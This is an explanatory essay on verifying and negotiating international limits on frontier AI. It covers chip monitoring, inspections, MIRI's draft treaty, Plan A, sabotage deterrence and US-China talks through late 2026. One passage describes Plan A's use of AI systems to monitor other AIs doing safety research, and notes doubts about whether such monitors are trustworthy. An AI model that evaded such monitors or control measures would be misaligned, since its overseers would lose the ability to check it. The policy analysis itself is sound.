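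Slowing the connections between groups of chips is a simpler option. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest closely linking chips in groups of perhaps 128 and giving each group only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But it wouldn't stop AI systems from doing AI research, because code and experimental plans are also text.

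Checks built into hardware would be less intrusive than constant visits but are further from being ready. One proposal adds a secure processor to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps and tamper-proof cases among the unsolved problems.

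Cryptography may eventually let a data centre prove that it ran a declared program without revealing the program's secrets. The proofs take a lot of computing, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers need to solve before the method is practical.

Forecasts of when governments could rely on these methods are fairly vague. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think that most technical methods need years of research but that physical access can often replace them. A government that wanted an agreement now would therefore have to let inspectors see much more than it would need to after a few years of preparation.

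### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no truck left with a banned SS-20 missile (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a plant in Utah.

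Watching the gate worked for missiles because they are too big to smuggle out. Inspectors could watch for chips in the same way, but someone could send a finished model out of a data centre over a cable. Inspectors would also need the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, because a side that was cheating wouldn't declare all its data centres.

Employees may know about such a site even if no satellite can find it. If a secret project employs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about an 87% chance that somebody reports it that year. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. AI that automates research could weaken this check by letting a project employ fewer people. A state can also choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talks, so these percentages are probably too high for a military project.

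Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but that evidence can be hard to use. A government that learns of a secret data centre from a spy may not be able to prove it exists without exposing the spy. The accused government can deny it, and other countries may not know whom to believe.

### When better methods replace chips

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips for a month today, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. A developer could train the same model in a month with about 33,000 chips after one year and 11,000 after two. Soon after that, the data centre required would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

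*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) therefore proposes very low limits. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and allows no more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in total at 2025 prices) outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take almost five years to reach 10^24 operations. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year, after five years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today.

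So the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues point out that countries already restrict nuclear and chemical weapons research. But unlike someone who invents a better way to enrich uranium, who still needs uranium, someone who invents a better training method may already have enough chips to use it. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work, but a small team could hide a discovery until it was ready to use it. Koopmanschap and Barten say researchers have not yet worked out how much such bans would slow the decline in the computing power needed.

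Limits on AI systems that do AI research would be hard to check for a similar reason. A chip running an AI system that does research may look much like one running a customer-service assistant. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to know what the system was working on, which a company would want to keep secret.

### Checking without revealing secrets

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal check as one that shows a rival is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. That is fairly easy for traffic statistics but much harder for a secret like the Coca-Cola formula. AI companies have the same problem. Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA. A model's design might help a competitor copy it, but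 an evaluator might also need to see the design to judge whether the model is safe.

Restrictions meant to protect secrets can make an evaluator's work much less useful. A METR employee wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question for the *Frontier Risk Report* in advance and couldn't simply ask companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints. During another exercise, one METR employee couldn't discuss the work with his manager for three weeks.

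Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but attackers would have reason to try much harder against an organisation that knew the secrets of several frontier developers.

Governments have more to lose from inspections. A data centre may do work for the military or the intelligence services, and an inspector who learns where it is and how its power supply works also learns how to attack it. One solution is to do the checking inside the building and release only the result, such as whether any job exceeded 10^24 operations. The system made from ordinary components would work like this, and wouldn't let confidential data leave the site even in encrypted form. Each side would still need to be confident that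 the other hadn't rigged the equipment to spy or give false results.

Equipment that can switch chips off is even riskier, because whoever controls it could shut down a rival's hospitals or weapons along with its AI research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would make abuse harder, but it might let a cheater's ally block a justified shutdown.

### How openness affects the race

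The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the United States and China see almost all of each other's AI research. The METR employee thinks it would then be "almost trivial" to verify whether companies were following an agreed safety practice, because rival researchers could look for themselves. But the companies would lose most of their valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead. If the agreement later collapsed, both countries could start racing again with the same methods and a smaller gap between them, which is a dangerous starting point in the 2013 race model.

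Rivals could instead learn only whether each of them is complying, though even that can reveal something about capabilities. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company that announced the start of its 60-day wait would be telling everyone that it had a significantly more capable model. A rival outside the agreement might respond by hurrying.

Evaluators could avoid this by reporting on the same day each month whether each company had kept the rules, without saying whether any company was in a waiting period. A breach could then go unreported for up to a month. That would be acceptable if the companies could tolerate a six-month delay, but not if a company that cheated could win the race in three weeks.

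States without an agreement also need to see what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. For this to remain stable, security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see inside. Agreed inspections would let a country protect its models properly and still show its rival that it wasn't about to win.

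## Agreements between states

An agreement between the United States and China would last only as long as both countries preferred keeping it to breaking it. Two groups have worked out in detail what the two countries could agree to. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty with numbered articles. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the story it had used to test its proposals step by step.

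In both drafts, the two countries stop racing and put nearly all the world's AI chips under joint monitoring. Plan A then lets AI improve at a pace both governments control, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. MIRI's draft stops AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | The United States and China. Other countries join later, without a real vote. | A coalition that any country can join, led by the United States and China. |
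| Limits | A ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise together. | No training run above 10^24 operations, and no research that advances towards superintelligence. |
| Exceptions | Companies can train and sell AI below the ceiling. | Existing models stay in use. The coalition can permit narrow systems, such as medical ones. |
| Enforcement | Each country can destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own. | Diplomacy, sanctions and export controls, then action to disrupt the project. |
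| Duration | Until about 2040. | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades. |
| Costs the drafters admit | Research secrets, and a risk that officials approve unsafe AI. | Useful AI, the American lead, leaked secrets, business losses and possible abuse of power. |

### Who would make the decisions

MIRI's draft gives most power to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can act only if all members agree, and any member can veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. The head of that body can change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

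These vetoes make it hard to tighten the limits. If training methods became three times as efficient each year despite the ban on research, the council would have to cut the training limit to a ninth of its original level after two years to keep it equally strict. Either country could veto that cut.

Plan A relies on openness instead of voting rules. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, the countries let each other see all their AI research, and if one objects to something, they discuss it and may agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining at length how to monitor chips but hardly mentioning how to reach decisions.

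This could matter even if both sides were honest. Suppose China wants to raise the ceiling in 2032 and the United States wants to wait until 2033. Neither is likely to destroy the other's chips, and lose its own, over a one-year difference. Under MIRI's rules, the ceiling would stay the same, so both sides would at least know what happens when they can't agree.

### What the drafts limit and allow

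In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that the two countries would first take control of the supply of new chips, then find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the whole world would also stop training new models for a time. *ai 2040 transparency plan* puts this halt at about six months in 2029.

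In Plan A, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek start training more capable models again in the early 2030s, below a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Most of the improvement is meant to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because governments can count chips more easily than they can track new algorithms.

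MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is one-hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also cap further training of older models at 10^23 operations, because many people have already downloaded them.

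Smaller training runs also need permission if they use more than 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, so a Chinese inspector could delay an American hospital's model. To reduce such delays, the technical body can approve types of work in advance, such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety testing. It can also let these projects exceed the main limit, unless the United States or China vetoes the exception.

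MIRI's draft would allow less intrusive inspections of military and intelligence data centres. That might make the treaty easier to sign, but Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might consider it unfair. Plan A has a different problem with military power, because very fast economic growth could start another race. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

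The drafts differ so much because their writers disagree about whether AI can help make superintelligence safe. In Plan A, huge numbers of AI systems as capable as the best human experts work on the problem inside guarded data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Scher and colleagues doubt that such systems would be both trustworthy enough and capable enough, and call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble". They would stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, partly because after that point inspectors would have to check what models were used for as well as how companies trained them.

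### How the parties would enforce the limits

In MIRI's draft agreement, countries outside the coalition can't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, the others first use diplomacy and sanctions, and can then disrupt its project. Companies could still own advanced chips, but members must move any group of more than 16 to a declared site within 120 days, so that the chips are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable.

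Plan A makes each country's chips vulnerable to the other, so a country caught cheating could lose all the chips in its monitored data centres. To win by cheating, a country would need enough hidden chips to succeed without the monitored ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the rest.

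Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips a country hides, not just on their share of the world total. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so 1.5% is about 300,000. A country with about 100,000 of those could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. But AI chips usually last only a few years, so a country that couldn't secretly replace its hidden chips would have fewer each year.

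The ten-year estimate also depends on slowing down research into algorithms. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a hidden chip could do the work of about 59,000 of today's chips after ten years, compared with about 58 if they became one and a half times as efficient every year. Plan A's openness makes this progress harder to control, because a secret project could use every improvement that researchers elsewhere published.

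### When the limits would end

In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says the transition should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Plan A allows about that long because it doesn't expect the agreement to last much longer. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms might also let people train dangerous AI on university computers within a few decades. While the world waits, it still faces dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

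MIRI's draft sets no target date for lifting its restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want good protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough.

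The two groups' views on duration are closer than their drafts suggest. The AI Futures Project describes a much longer halt, Plan S, and says it might be better than Plan A. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement may not last as long as necessary. Leaders could eventually have to choose between keeping it, at the risk that a secret project succeeds, and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

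The naval treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, shows that countries can agree to arms limits below what they already have. It required Britain, the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But Japan withdrew at the end of 1936, less than 15 years after signing.

The drafters are fairly open about what else could go wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that governments with the power to monitor training and track researchers could use it against their own citizens. The AI Futures Project accepts that total openness is incompatible with the highest level of security for algorithms. Its list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to companies, officials who approve unsafe systems because they want their own projects to succeed, and a leader who races ahead and openly challenges other countries to stop him.

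### Paying a rival to stay out of the race

A country that is behind might give up the race if it could get many of the benefits anyway. In Stafford and Trager's "IAEA solution", the leader shares technology with countries that give up the race. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't making weapons.

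Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing 0, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning, and the extra danger from racing lowers each side's payoff by 5. Racing is then worth 15 to the laggard and 75 to the leader. Now suppose the leader offers the laggard AI services worth 20 in exchange for staying out, and providing them lowers the leader's payoff by 10. If the laggard accepts, it gets 20 and the leader, who no longer has a rival, gets 90, so both are better off.

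But the laggard may learn how to build better AI by using these services. If its chance of winning rises to 22%, racing becomes worth 17, so it still stays out of the race. If its chance rises to 35%, racing becomes worth 30, and it breaks the agreement even though it loses the services. The agreement works only if the benefits the leader can withdraw are worth more to the laggard than racing with what it has learned. The leader should therefore offer access to AI systems running on its own computers and keep the weights and training methods to itself.

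When a country can't take back the help it has given, the recipient may use it in ways the giver didn't intend. In 1974, for example, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The laggard also has to trust the leader not to cut off the services once the laggard has fallen too far behind to catch up. And a close rival needs a larger offer. If the laggard has a 45% chance of winning, racing is worth 40 to it, so the leader has to offer twice as much as before just to match that. The IAEA solution may therefore suit countries well behind the leaders better than it suits China.

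### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Sabotage could range from cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They think the great powers are already in roughly this situation, and compare it with nuclear deterrence. To make the situation more stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear how a state would respond to different provocations.

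The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the question of when to act. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but AI improves gradually and often in secret. A government might not know that a rival was close to superintelligence until it was too late, or might attack a project that was never going to succeed.

The threat also has to be believable. Suppose China would lose 100 from American dominance and 200 from a war, and attacking American data centres has a 30% chance of starting that war. The attack then has an expected loss of 60. If it has an 80% chance of stopping the American project, it is worthwhile for China only when the project is more than 75% likely to succeed. The United States could bring its project close to that point before it had to take the threat seriously. If better defences reduced the attack's chance of success to 50%, attacking would never be worthwhile and the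 threat would no longer work. If China saw those defences being built, it might attack before they were ready.

Even successful sabotage may only delay a developer, because it can keep copies of its model and rebuild elsewhere. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme in secret. A state that feared sabotage might hide its AI work in the same way, which would make the work harder to target and an agreement harder to check.

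Plan A uses a similar threat but adds inspections and an agreed ceiling, so each side has a better idea of what the other is doing and what would count as a violation. That should reduce the risk of attacking by mistake. The plan doesn't help much if both sides could hide enough chips to survive losing the rest.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

So far, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but not to slow down. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. American officials wanted to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September during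 trade talks in the United States.

On September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese statement, quoted with the American one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name isn't evidence that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense.

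US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

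In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He suggests that they could do so when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country, for example. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the focus to be on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without a quick explanation, the country under attack might think the other had done it deliberately.

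Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. This seems to go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate on security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

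The competition hasn't eased. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent insisted that America "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but that he wouldn't accept any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

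The next session of the dialogue was due in November. By the start of December, neither government appeared to have announced any results, though AI did come up in Shenzhen. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. Scher and colleagues' proposal for a gradual start begins with openness and building trust, so the incident channel could be an early step towards a treaty, but it could just as easily remain only a way to communicate while the two countries keep racing.

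### Whether China would refuse or cheat

The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept Plan A because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. China also has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. This is a fairly good explanation, but a tie would require the United States to give up its lead, which makes it harder to win support for the deal in Washington. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their interests as usual. That is a big assumption, given that the American president says whoever wins in AI wins everything.

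Scher and colleagues admit that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk of extinction. This is probably the weakest of their replies, because leaders may hear the same warnings and still disagree about the danger, and even a frightened government may race if it expects its rival to.

The drafters have better answers on cheating, at least while frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that detecting a violation is only part of the problem, because inspections can't give a country a reason to keep an agreement after its leaders or the balance of power have changed.

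Plan A does offer a reason to stay, since a country that leaves could lose its chips and the income they bring. That might deter open cheating, but a government could still stretch the rules little by little, betting that its rival wouldn't destroy both countries' data centres over a small violation.

### Whether two governments would control everyone else

Countries such as India and Brazil might reasonably object to a treaty that lets the United States and China decide what AI anyone may build. Under MIRI's draft, they could join and follow the rules without a vote on the council, or stay out and lose access to AI chips. Taiwan would be in an especially awkward position because it makes most of the advanced chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

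They reply that the council could admit more members, and that having no agreement may be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That risk is a reason to prefer the treaty to an uncontrolled race, but the treaty doesn't protect other countries from the two governments in charge. Either government could veto a new member or block a higher limit that everyone else wanted.

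Plan A offers other countries a share of the wealth from AI, data centres on their territory and access to the same systems. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, because those countries couldn't do much with AI by themselves. That makes the promise less reassuring, because if the United States and China don't need other countries' cooperation, they can stop sharing whenever they like, just as the winner of a race might refuse to honour a windfall clause.

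### What delay would cost

Slowing AI down could delay cures for diseases and other progress that saves lives. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths if it went well. A ten-year delay would then lead to 300 million more deaths, just under 4% of the world's population. By this rough calculation, which counts only people alive today and treats every death as equally bad, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by at least four percentage points.

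By the same reasoning, a 40-year delay would lead to 1.2 billion deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 15 percentage points. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their agreement. With these numbers, a 10% chance would justify a delay of about 27 years at most, and only if the delay removed the risk completely. The case for waiting longer is stronger if we count future generations or give less weight to deaths in old age. It is also stronger if medical AI, which their draft allows, could prevent many of the deaths without superintelligence.

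Plan A replies that its slower world would still be much richer than people expect. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year. In the story, each American receives a yearly payment that grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These figures assume that AI systems as good as the best human experts would be extremely productive while remaining under control. If the systems are less useful, the plan has a much weaker answer to people who worry about slower growth. MIRI's draft can't give this answer, because it stops AI development before systems reach that level.

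### Other countries and open models

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China agreed to stop AI development but no other country did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If only the United States stopped, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

They expect most countries to join in return for security and access to AI, but their main answer is to control the supply of chips. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them, so the United States and China could make it very hard for an outsider to build a large data centre. Chip control is one of the stronger replies, though it depends on frontier AI continuing to need large numbers of chips. Plan A's open research would also give outsiders better algorithms for the chips they already had. The AI Futures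 Project objected to restricting publication because the public would find it harder to judge whether AI was safe, but it was open to restrictions if there was enough political support.

Neither draft can do much about models that people have already downloaded. MIRI's limit on further training would be hard to enforce, because 16 chips outside monitored sites could reach it in ten weeks to six months, depending on how efficiently they ran. Scher and colleagues considered this acceptable because they didn't think the models of 2025 could speed up AI research very much. If governments wait longer to sign, people will be able to keep more capable models.
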